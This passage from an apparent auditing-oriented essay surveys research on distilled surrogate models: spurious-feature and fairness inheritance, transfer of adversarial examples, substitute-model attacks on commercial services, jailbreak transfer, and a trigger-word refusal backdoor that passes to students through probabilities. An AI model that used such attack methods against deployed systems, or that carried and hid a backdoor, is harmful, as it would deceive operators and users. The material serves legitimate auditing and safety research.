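|---|---|
| Teacher A, temperature 4 | +0.007 |
| Teacher B, temperature 4 | +0.026 |
| Teacher A, temperature 1 | +0.001 |
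| Teacher B, temperature 1 | 0.000 |
| Teacher A's top answers only | 0.000 |
| One member of A rather than another, temperature 4 | +0.022 and +0.019 |
| A transformer rather than A, temperature 4 | +0.043 |

The temperature matters so much because accurate teachers mostly give the same top answer and differ in the small probabilities they assign to the other classes. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities were too small to affect training much.

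An engineer tuning for accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy was highest at temperature 1. The students at temperature 4 lost about 1.6 points of macro-F1, which is a loss worth accepting for an auditor.

The shifts are small, though. The independent student's preference between two members of the ensemble should be pure noise, and its median was 0.006, so a shift of +0.007 is weak evidence. The shift towards teacher A also appeared in only half of the 18 test periods. The last three rows are better evidence of what causes the effect, especially the two teachers that differed only in their random seed, but Abbasi added these rows after seeing the main results.

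Abbasi also argues that the students at temperature 4 inherited a weakness. Both teachers were worse than the independent student at recognising unfamiliar services from a familiar category, scoring 0.805 and 0.788 against its 0.846, where 0.5 is chance. The student distilled from A also scored 0.788. But a student trained without a teacher, on slightly softened true labels, scored 0.795, so most of the drop from 0.846 may come from softening the labels rather than from the teacher.

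These results don't show that reliance on a particular feature passes from teacher to student, because Abbasi applied the swap to energy scores, not the planted shortcut. The experiments also used small models, traffic from one network, and an artificial planted feature. Abbasi removed likely real shortcuts, such as server addresses, from the inputs instead of testing them. The experiments also didn't include the condition most useful to an auditor, in which the teacher relies on the feature and the student's queries set it at random.

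### Shortcuts that the teacher ignores

A surrogate can also learn a shortcut that the original doesn't use. The earlier example of low income and Northside showed how this could happen when two features always coincide. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) produced the same false alarm in image classifiers in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*.

Their teachers were ordinary photograph classifiers, and the students had to learn to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. Chormai and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of the students' training images, with a different digit for each kind of bird. In the test images, the digits were random. The teachers ignored them and stayed at least 97% accurate. These are the accuracies of students that learned only from the teachers' output probabilities:

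| Teacher | No images with digits | Half with digits | All with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101 | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B16 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

A student that looked only at the digit would score 20%, so the last student had learned little else. Neither using the teacher's soft labels nor leaving out the true labels prevented this. An auditor could face a worse problem, because Chormai and colleagues selected the best version of each student using images with random digits, which someone who didn't know about the digits could not do.

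In the middle column, half of the training images had no digit, so the students had plenty of chances to learn about birds. Half of the test images also had no digit. If the WideResNet101 student was still about 90% accurate on those, it must have been only about 35% accurate on the test images with a digit. The auditor therefore needs queries in which the suspected feature conflicts with the other features, because leaving it out of some queries is not enough.

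Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, report similar results for chest X-rays. They added a small square to the student's training images that correlated perfectly with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, but trained the teacher on images without the square. They then compared how often each model detected the disease in patients whose images fit the planted pattern and in patients whose images did not. The two detection rates differed by 100 percentage points for a student trained without a teacher, 66 for one distilled from the teacher's final outputs, and 8 for one that also matched five of the teacher's internal layers.

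An outside auditor cannot match internal layers, so she would get something like the 66. She may do a little better, because Boland and colleagues gave the true labels as much weight as the teacher's outputs, and those labels rewarded the shortcut. But the bird experiment shows that removing the true labels doesn't solve the problem.

### Do students treat groups as their teachers do?

Some flaws appear as worse results for a group of people, with no single input to flip. Distillation can worsen these results even when overall accuracy improves. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled random forests that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The distilled students were 3.1 percentage points more accurate overall than students trained without a teacher, but 5.9 points less accurate for Asian men and 2.4 points less for Black women.

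In one experiment on ImageNet photographs, Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes by 2.6 points. But on CIFAR-100, distillation improved accuracy both on average and on the worst class, and it hurt the worst class only when they made some classes rare.

To find the cause, they sorted that data set's classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the true one. The students were generally even less accurate than the teacher on these groups. So when a surrogate does badly on a group of classes, the original may also do badly on it, but not as badly as the surrogate.

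Their remedy is to reduce the teacher's weight for classes where it performs poorly, down to zero if it is usually wrong. An auditor should not use this remedy, for the same reason that she leaves out the true labels.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, looked at how temperature affects such differences. They trained five students at each temperature and tested, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. For one pair of networks, the number of classes with a significant difference was:

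| Temperature | Distilled vs independent student | Distilled student vs teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |

As the temperature rose, the student's strengths and weaknesses became less like those of an independent student and more like the teacher's. At this significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would differ by chance, so the students at temperature 10 were fairly close to their teachers. This agrees with Abbasi's finding that a higher temperature transfers more from the teacher to the student, although the trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 and above.

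Students that matched the teacher more closely by class could still differ from it in unfairness. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also trained models to detect toxic posts, and measured the largest gap in true or false positive rates between posts that mentioned gender and posts that did not. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for the teacher and 4.8 for the independent student. For distilled students, it fell steadily as the temperature rose, reaching 1.3 at a temperature of 9. A low-temperature surrogate would therefore have exaggerated the original's unfairness, and a high-temperature one would have slightly understated it. They did not train a control student on softened labels without a teacher, so some of this effect may not come from the teacher.

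An auditor who already has a group in mind has no reason to rely on the surrogate's figure, because she can compare the original model's outputs for the two groups, along with the true outcomes if she has them. The surrogate is more useful for finding groups she had not thought of.

### Spurious signals in on-policy distillation

A teacher language model can pass on habits that have little to do with the question. In on-policy distillation, it may reward a stock phrase in the student's answer regardless of the prompt. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this a spurious signal. This differs from reliance on a spurious feature because the teacher's judgement ignores the input instead of relying on the wrong part of it.

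They look for such signals by removing the prompt. For each token (a word or part of one) in the student's answer, they calculate

$$A=\log p_{\text{student}}-\log p_{\text{teacher}}$$

once with the prompt and once without it, keeping the answer so far the same. If $A$ is large but barely changes, they drop that token from training. This raised average scores from 50.5 to 54.0 on tests of visual understanding and from 60.4 to 63.5 on visual reasoning.

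These gains suggest that the dropped signals did more harm than good, but they aren't evidence that a student had inherited any particular habit. The measure can also miss a teacher's reliance on the prompt. If removing the prompt lowers both models' log-probabilities for a token by 3, $A$ stays the same, even though the teacher's judgement depended heavily on the prompt. An auditor would do better to look at the teacher's probabilities separately, if she can get them. She should also keep the tokens that Jiang and colleagues discard, because a habit that doesn't depend on the question may be what she wants to find.

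### When a surrogate can show the original's reliance

These studies support three conditions for trusting a surrogate to show how much its teacher relies on a spurious feature. None of their experiments met all three conditions with a teacher known to rely on the feature, so it is unclear how accurate the surrogate's estimate would be even when all three are met.

A student is more likely to pick up its teacher's reliance on a spurious feature if that feature is present and varied in the queries. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* points out that distillation constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs it uses. If postcode never varies independently of income, for example, nothing in training forces the surrogate to treat the two as the original does. Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of making students handle shortcuts more like their teachers, and better-balanced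 data worked best. It reduced the difference between teacher and student on their measure from 12.7 points to 8.2, compared with 9.9 for distilling through a series of intermediate sizes and 11.5 for starting the student from the teacher's weights.

**The surrogate can represent the feature and its alternatives.** It needs a postcode input and enough capacity to represent whatever else the original uses. Without that capacity, it may wrongly attribute other effects to postcode. If the original penalises a postcode only for people with short credit histories, an additive surrogate without pair terms will apply a smaller penalty to everyone who lives there.

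Whether a student picks up its teacher's reliance on a feature depends partly on how much detail the teacher's outputs carry. Suppose a lender declines anyone with a risk above 20%, and a postcode adds 7 percentage points. If the lender returns only decisions, the postcode changes the outcome only for applicants whose risk would otherwise be between 13% and 20%. Probabilities would show the effect for every applicant. Abbasi's student models that copied only their teacher's top answers picked up no trace of its scores, but that doesn't mean decisions are useless for measuring reliance. An auditor who can get only decisions should send mostly queries near the cut-off, with the postcode set at random.

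## When does an error found by attacking a surrogate also occur in the original?

The altered photographs that Ojha and colleagues used are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that should not change the right answer but makes a model get it wrong. They made theirs to fool the teacher, whereas an auditor searches for failures on her surrogate and tries them on the original. If the original also fails, the error has transferred, and she has confirmed it without needing to know how closely the two models agree elsewhere. The transfer rate is the share of failures found on the surrogate that also occur in the original.

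*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) counts an error as transferred only if both models classify the unaltered input $x$ correctly and give the altered input $x'$ the same wrong answer, with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. Other studies count any wrong answer from the original model, which can give a higher transfer rate when there are more than two classes.

Limiting the size of the change to $\varepsilon$ is a rough way to ensure that the right answer stays the same. It works fairly well for photographs but not for loan applications, where a slightly higher income can rightly turn a borderline refusal into an approval. The auditor should therefore let the search alter only details that ought not to matter, such as the postcode. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used a similar restriction in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* when they attacked detectors of malicious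 Android apps. Their search could add features to an app but not remove any, so that the app would keep working.

### How gradients affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with a first-order approximation, which treats the original as if it were linear near the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the original's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's. A small change $v$ raises the original's loss by about $v\cdot g$. The auditor doesn't know $g$, so she makes the change that does the most damage to her surrogate, $v=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. The original's loss then rises by

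$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If she could see inside the original, she would follow $g$ itself and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the possible damage that carries over from the surrogate.

Suppose the lender's model approves an applicant with a score 0.6 above the cut-off, and the score can fall by at most 2 for each unit of change in the application. Someone who knew the original's gradient could reverse the decision with a change of size 0.3. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the original's is 0.3, a change of the same size along the surrogate's gradient lowers the score by only $0.3\times2\times0.3=0.18$, and the approval stands. The auditor needs a change of size 1, about 3.3 times as large, and the linear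 approximation may not hold over that distance.

Whether 0.3 is a good cosine depends on the number of features. With $d$ features, a random change typically has a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ with the original's gradient. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the size of that cosine is about 0.036, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 is about eight times as effective as a random change. For a loan form with 16 fields, it is already about 0.25. Attacking a surrogate is therefore much more useful for images than for short forms.

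If the lender returns exact scores, the auditor could estimate the original's gradient for one applicant with 17 queries. She would submit the application once unchanged and then once for each of its 16 fields, with a small change to that field alone. With that estimate, she would not need a surrogate to search near that applicant. The same approach would take more than 150,000 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

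The formula also contains the length of the original's gradient, $\|g\|$, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. So when few failures transfer, the surrogate may be poorly aligned with the original, or the original may be hard to attack.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on several kinds of classifier that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates on a separate set of images, without any answers from the model under attack. The better a surrogate's gradient aligned with that model's gradient, the more of the attack's damage carried over. Strongly regularised surrogates, which learn smoother functions, transferred better on average than less regularised ones of the same kind, even with only a fifth of the training data. A surrogate with a jagged loss fails in many small regions where other models don't.

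This advice is compatible with the earlier finding that small students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes, because a surrogate can be smooth enough to give a useful gradient and still lack much of the original's detail. An auditor could use a smooth surrogate for adversarial search and a larger one to look for ordinary mistakes.

Random forests often failed on digits altered to fool other models, so Demontis and colleagues looked inside the trees and found a fault that a reader could understand. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

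### Do models share fragile features?

The formula doesn't explain why the gradients of separately trained models should align at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause is in the data. Some patterns really do predict the right answer, but a tiny change can reverse them. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a feature $f(x)$ with an average of zero, the feature is useful if

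$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

and robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+v)\Big]>0$$

A feature that passes only the first test is useful but fragile. Suppose people who ask to borrow a round sum default slightly more often. Models trained separately on two lenders' records could both learn this, and an applicant could improve her score with both lenders by asking for £9,990 instead of £10,000.

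To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network put each one in a wrong class. They relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so to a person the whole data set looks mislabelled. Yet when the wrong classes were random, a network trained on this data classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of normal photographs.

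In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh objected that the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. These traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment. They are less likely to explain the result of another version, in which Ilyas and colleagues always moved a photograph to the next class on the list. In that version, the robust features pointed to the wrong class, but the network was still 43.7% accurate.

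Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features to transfer. They trained five network designs on the version with fixed wrong classes. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

In reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images without useful features in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by searching for images that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way. These images succeeded on the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial images. A network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Nakkiran also produced fragile networks by mislabelling a tenth of the images in a very simple task. Tiny changes to the images made these networks fail, although a simple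 rule would have withstood changes 90 times larger.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they took the lack of transfer as further evidence that shared features cause transfer. Both sides therefore agree that failures tend to transfer when they are based on shared features but not when they are peculiar to one network, which is what matters most to an auditor.

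Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output before and after each successful attack. They divided that difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the copies hardly noticed the change, so the failure is a "bug" of the attacked network. A value of 1 means that the change looked as large to them as a real change of class. On CIFAR-10, with bugs defined as values below 0.1, the results were:

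| Largest change to any pixel value (out of 255) | Network's accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest change that causes an error in the surrogate is the least likely to cause one in the original, though an auditor might expect it to be the most impressive evidence. She should allow somewhat larger changes and prefer failures in which the surrogate is confidently wrong.

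She can also screen out many bugs before testing the original. She can train several surrogates from different random starts and keep only the failures they share. She can also disturb each image at random and discard those that return to the correct label. When Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, standard adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Images made to fool only one network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time.

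This screening has a limit, because Crawford and colleagues compared networks of the same design and the original may have a different one.

### Substitute models for online services

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues ran the first practical test of this approach on a remote model. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a classifier and returned only its top answers. They then built a substitute without using that training data, in one version starting with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

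Papernot and colleagues started with a hundred digits, too few to train a useful substitute. They used the substitute to choose more inputs, since random noise did not work as a source of queries. In each round, they altered a copy of each digit in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, got a label for it from MetaMind and retrained the substitute. This doubled the data each time, so six rounds produced 6,400 examples.

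The resulting substitute was 67.0% accurate, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's model, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial digits made with it. When the substitute started from 150 standard test digits, it was 81.20% accurate, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples made with a less accurate substitute transferred at least as well as those made with more accurate ones. Poor overall accuracy is therefore not enough reason to reject a surrogate for finding errors that also occur in the original.

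Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial digits. These figures are less alarming than they look, partly because the researchers had created the models on their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service learned from small data sets supplied by the user, unlike the company's own image-recognition system. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that Amazon's service used logistic regression, the same type of model as the substitute in the attack. The changes to the images were also large. In the MetaMind results, each pixel could change by 30% of the full brightness range, so an auditor would want to know how often random changes of that size cause errors.

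### Imitating translation systems

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked translation systems in public use. They used Google, Bing and Systran to translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German, and trained an imitation model of each system on the results. They estimated that the data for their English–German models could cost as little as $10. The imitations came within 0.6 points of the real systems on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

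Wallace and colleagues then used the imitations' gradients to choose which words to replace in an English sentence. They tried two kinds of attack on all three systems. One aimed to turn a word in the translation into its opposite. The other scrambled the English into nonsense while keeping the translation unchanged. Both worked on the imitations for more than three-quarters of the sentences. Of those successes, the share that transferred was:

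| Attack | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a word into its opposite | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Scrambling the input without changing the translation | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Most of the failures found in the imitations therefore did not occur in the original systems, even though the imitations translated almost as well. An auditor can check each candidate failure with only a query or two to the original.

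To see whether imitation helped, Wallace and colleagues attacked a similar model trained on public translations instead of Google's. Its failures transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as the imitation's. They do not say which attack the 8.8% covers. If the imitation's comparable rate is 17.5%, and candidates succeed independently, an auditor with ten candidates has an 85% chance of finding at least one real failure with the imitation and a 60% chance with the model trained on public translations.

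The advantage was larger in a simulation where Wallace and colleagues trained the models themselves. Scrambling attacks transferred from an imitation to its target 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Imitation may not explain the whole difference, because the imitation was trained on the same source sentences as its target, while the other two models shared none.

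They also looked for phrases that cause errors when added to almost any sentence. Such phrases are more useful to an auditor than a single bad translation because they reveal a pattern. One phrase found by attacking the Bing imitation made the real Bing drop the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test inputs.

The Systran test included a control. Adding a phrase found by attacking the imitation model gave translations with a BLEU score of 5.46 against Systran's original translations. Adding seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two attempts. This is strong evidence that the surrogate had revealed a specific weakness, because random text changed the translations much less. An auditor should run the same kind of control for any adversarial example, using random changes of the same size.

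### What does the mimic-attack guarantee assume?

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a repeated search on surrogates must eventually find a failure that transfers. Their method looks for failures near one chosen input. In each round, it trains a student on the original's probabilities, finds inputs that fool the student and tries them on the original. It then adds those inputs and the original's answers to the training data and trains the next student. The theorem assumes that:

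- The student matches the original on every input queried so far, with the same top answer and every probability within a small tolerance $\tau$.
- The difference between the two models changes gradually, with a slope of at most $\beta$ in every round.
- Every round finds a new input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the chosen one that fools the student.

All of these failing inputs lie in one small region, so an endless series of them cannot stay spread out. Sooner or later, a new one falls within $\tau/\beta$ of an input that the original has already answered. The models differ by at most $\tau$ at the old input, so at the new one they differ by at most

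$$\tau+\beta\cdot\frac{\tau}{\beta}=2\tau$$

If the student's wrong answer leads its next choice by more than $4\tau$, the original must give the same wrong answer. The proof therefore requires the student to be wrong by a margin fixed in advance, but the theorem doesn't list this condition. An auditor could meet it by ignoring failures with smaller margins.

The guarantee doesn't imply that every model has a failure near every input. If the original has no failure near a given input, students that meet the other conditions must eventually stop being confidently wrong there, so the third assumption fails. The search would then correctly end without finding a flaw.

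The theorem also sets no limit on the number of rounds. A standard packing argument gives an upper limit. In a region of radius $\varepsilon$ with $d$ features, the number of inputs that can all be at least $s=\tau/\beta$ apart is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{s}\right)^d$$

If $s$ is half of $\varepsilon$, this is about 9.8 million for a loan form with ten numerical fields. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is a number with more than 2,000 digits. So the guarantee is of little practical use for images, even if all its assumptions hold.

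The assumption about matching is also doubtful for large data sets, because the students Stanton and colleagues trained often failed to match their teachers even on the training images. The assumption is easier to satisfy with a few dozen inputs. The theorem covers only originals that return probabilities. Lukyanov and colleagues write that it would need significant changes to cover a lender's model that returns only "approved" or "declined".

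In practice, the search was much faster than the theory requires. It found a failure in a CIFAR-10 classifier after an average of 32.8 queries with a small student network and 530 with a larger one. The small student started from only ten random images, so it cannot have been a good copy of the whole classifier, but it only had to resemble the original near one input. However, the averages leave out unsuccessful attacks. When Lukyanov and colleagues cut both the starting set and the number of candidates per round to five, the search reached its limit without finding any failure.

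### When failures do not transfer

If an auditor tries 100 of her surrogate's failures on the original and none transfers, the transfer rate for failures of that kind is probably below 3%, but the original may still have other weaknesses.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models that answer questions about images. Images designed to make one model misbehave worked on that model but rarely on any other, even when the two shared a major component. Attacks transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as two stages in the training of a single model. This is a serious warning against using any convenient open model as a stand-in for a closed one. It is weaker evidence against distilled surrogates, because the models in the study were not trained to imitate the targets.

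In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that training a surrogate chat model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests made jailbreaks found on the surrogate more likely to work on the target.

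## What passes from one language model to another through distillation?

A language model writes each token of its answer by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries, and then picking one. An outside auditor usually sees only the chosen tokens. To make her surrogate, she takes an open model that already writes fluently and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the original's outputs. With a lending model, she might train the surrogate from scratch instead. So what reaches a language model's surrogate depends on how much of the original's output she can record and on which model she starts from.

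### Three ways to distil a language model

The simplest way is to train the student on text that the teacher has written, which Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, call sequence-level distillation. For each prompt $x$, the teacher writes a response $y_T$, and the student learns to give that response a high probability by minimising

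$$L_{\text{text}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log P_S(y_T\mid x)\big]$$

A second way is to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, using the KL divergence as with classifiers, but the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose the teacher answers a question 90% of the time and refuses 10%. A student that never refuses has a reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_S\|P_T)$, of only $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, but its forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_T\|P_S)$, is infinite. Engineers often choose the reverse form because it stops a student from producing text that the teacher would almost never write. An auditor should prefer the forward form because the rare refusal may be what she is looking for.

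The third way is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token of the student's responses.

An outsider can always train a surrogate on the original's text, but matching the original's probabilities is harder because many services reveal them only in part or not at all (Hasan, 2026, *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*). On-policy distillation requires the original's probabilities for text the surrogate wrote, which a service can't supply if it returns only the original's responses.

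Sampled text is a better source than it looks. If the auditor samples at a temperature of 1, the expected loss for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_T}\big[-\log P_S(y\mid x)\big]=H(P_T)+\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)$$

The entropy $H(P_T)$ doesn't depend on the student, so with unlimited samples, training on sampled responses gives the same best student as matching probabilities. But samples are limited. If the original refuses a certain kind of request one time in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 responses contain no refusal. An auditor who always asks for the single most likely response will never see a refusal.

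### Do students reason as their teachers do?

Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks in mathematics, common sense and following instructions. Distillation raised the smallest students' average scores by up to 10%, but the 7-billion-parameter students gained only about 1.3%. In mathematics, students that scored higher did not agree with their teachers significantly more often. Even accurate students did not always reproduce their teachers' reasoning.

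The evidence about reasoning is weaker than the evidence about answers. Ramesh and colleagues used BLEU, the same translation score Wallace and colleagues used, to measure how similar the models' reasoning was. BLEU counts shared runs of words, so two models could make the same argument in different words and score low. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat the reasoning her surrogate writes out as an account of how the original reaches its answers.

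In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's responses, and human raters judged the imitations to be about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the imitations had learned ChatGPT's style but not much of its knowledge, since they had barely improved on tasks that the training responses did not cover well.

Hasan tested imitation with text alone, as an outsider would, using 5,000 prompts for training and testing. Distillation raised the average similarity in meaning between student and teacher responses from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama pair. The lower scores are for students that had never seen their teachers' responses, so most of the similarity did not come from imitation.

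Hasan then asked another language model to guess which of two responses came from the Qwen teacher. It guessed correctly 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after (chance is 50%). The remaining differences were clearest in style and format, in technical questions, and in prompts with small changes, such as altered wording. Choosing new training prompts where student and teacher disagreed did not consistently work better than sampling at random from every category, so an auditor with little time could use random sampling.

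A teacher's style passes to its students to some extent. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared students that were built on the same base models but distilled from several different teachers, and found that each tended to reproduce its own teacher's patterns of syntax. This was still true without the formatting markers that a student could simply have copied.

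### Broad changes and rare triggers

A flaw that appears in nearly every response should be easier to copy than one that appears only in special circumstances. The "tha" spelling was easy in this respect because "the" is so common in English. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad change with a rare one by giving each teacher one of two hidden properties.

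Some teachers trained on questions from a science test. Others learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. These teachers refused to answer whenever someone had inserted a certain set of common words, including "name", "difference" and "many", at random places in the prompt. Mansurov and colleagues then distilled students on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with either property. The share of triggered prompts that each student refused was:

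| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | Distilled on text | Distilled on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 100% | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

An auditor with access only to text would have missed the backdoor in all four cases. These results are also for the trigger that transferred best. A likely reason is that each trigger word slightly raises the probability of a refusal even on its own. The full probabilities include that small increase every time, but sampled text would show it only as an occasional refusal.

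Knowledge of the science test passed much more easily. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smaller Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after learning from text generated by a teacher that had trained on similar questions. It scored 49.2% when the teacher had not trained on such questions. The Gemma students hardly changed, but the Gemma teacher had not gained from its training either. It scored 88.6%, against 89.4% for the model of the same size without that training.

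Mansurov and colleagues also trained the students only on lists of numbers. The small Qwen student scored 56.3% on the science questions when the numbers came from the teacher that had studied those questions, and 47.4% when they came from the other teacher. Some of that gap is probably noise, since the second score is below the untrained student's 50.0%. But other researchers had already found that lists of numbers can pass on more than arithmetic.

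### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The teacher is an ordinary language model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to love owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and throw out any response that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

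Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. They found it with numbers, computer code and written reasoning. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one such vector. The vector makes the model favour cats and, as a side effect, changes which digits it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those digits also learns a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the digits, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

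This also explains why a shared starting model matters. Another model may represent cats with a vector that has different side effects on digits. For example, steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

### Why does a shared starting model help?

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

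The core of the proof is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights. The teacher takes one small training step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce its loss $L_T$, which might measure how rarely it names owls. Its weights become

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta,\qquad \Delta=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs change by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. Because the student also starts at $\theta_0$, it has the same Jacobian, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) builds its own explanation of subliminal learning on this fact. The student now takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This moves its weights by

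$$\delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

The effect on the teacher's loss, evaluated for the student, is about

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\delta=-\Delta\cdot\delta=-\eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2\le 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's loss on the owl task falls or stays the same, even though its training data contained nothing about owls. The loss stays the same only if $J\Delta=0$, meaning the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on the unrelated input.

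A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the teacher's training moves them by $(2,1)$, and the output on number prompts is the first weight minus the second, so $J=(1,-1)$. The teacher's output rises by 1. To raise its own output, the student moves along $(1,-1)$. This shifts the second weight away from the teacher's, but the dot product with $(2,1)$ is $2-1=1$, so the student moves in the teacher's direction overall. A student with different starting weights might have $J=(-1,0)$. If it also had to raise its output, it would move along $(-1,0)$, and the dot product would be $-2$. Imitating the teacher's numbers would then reduce this student's preference for owls.

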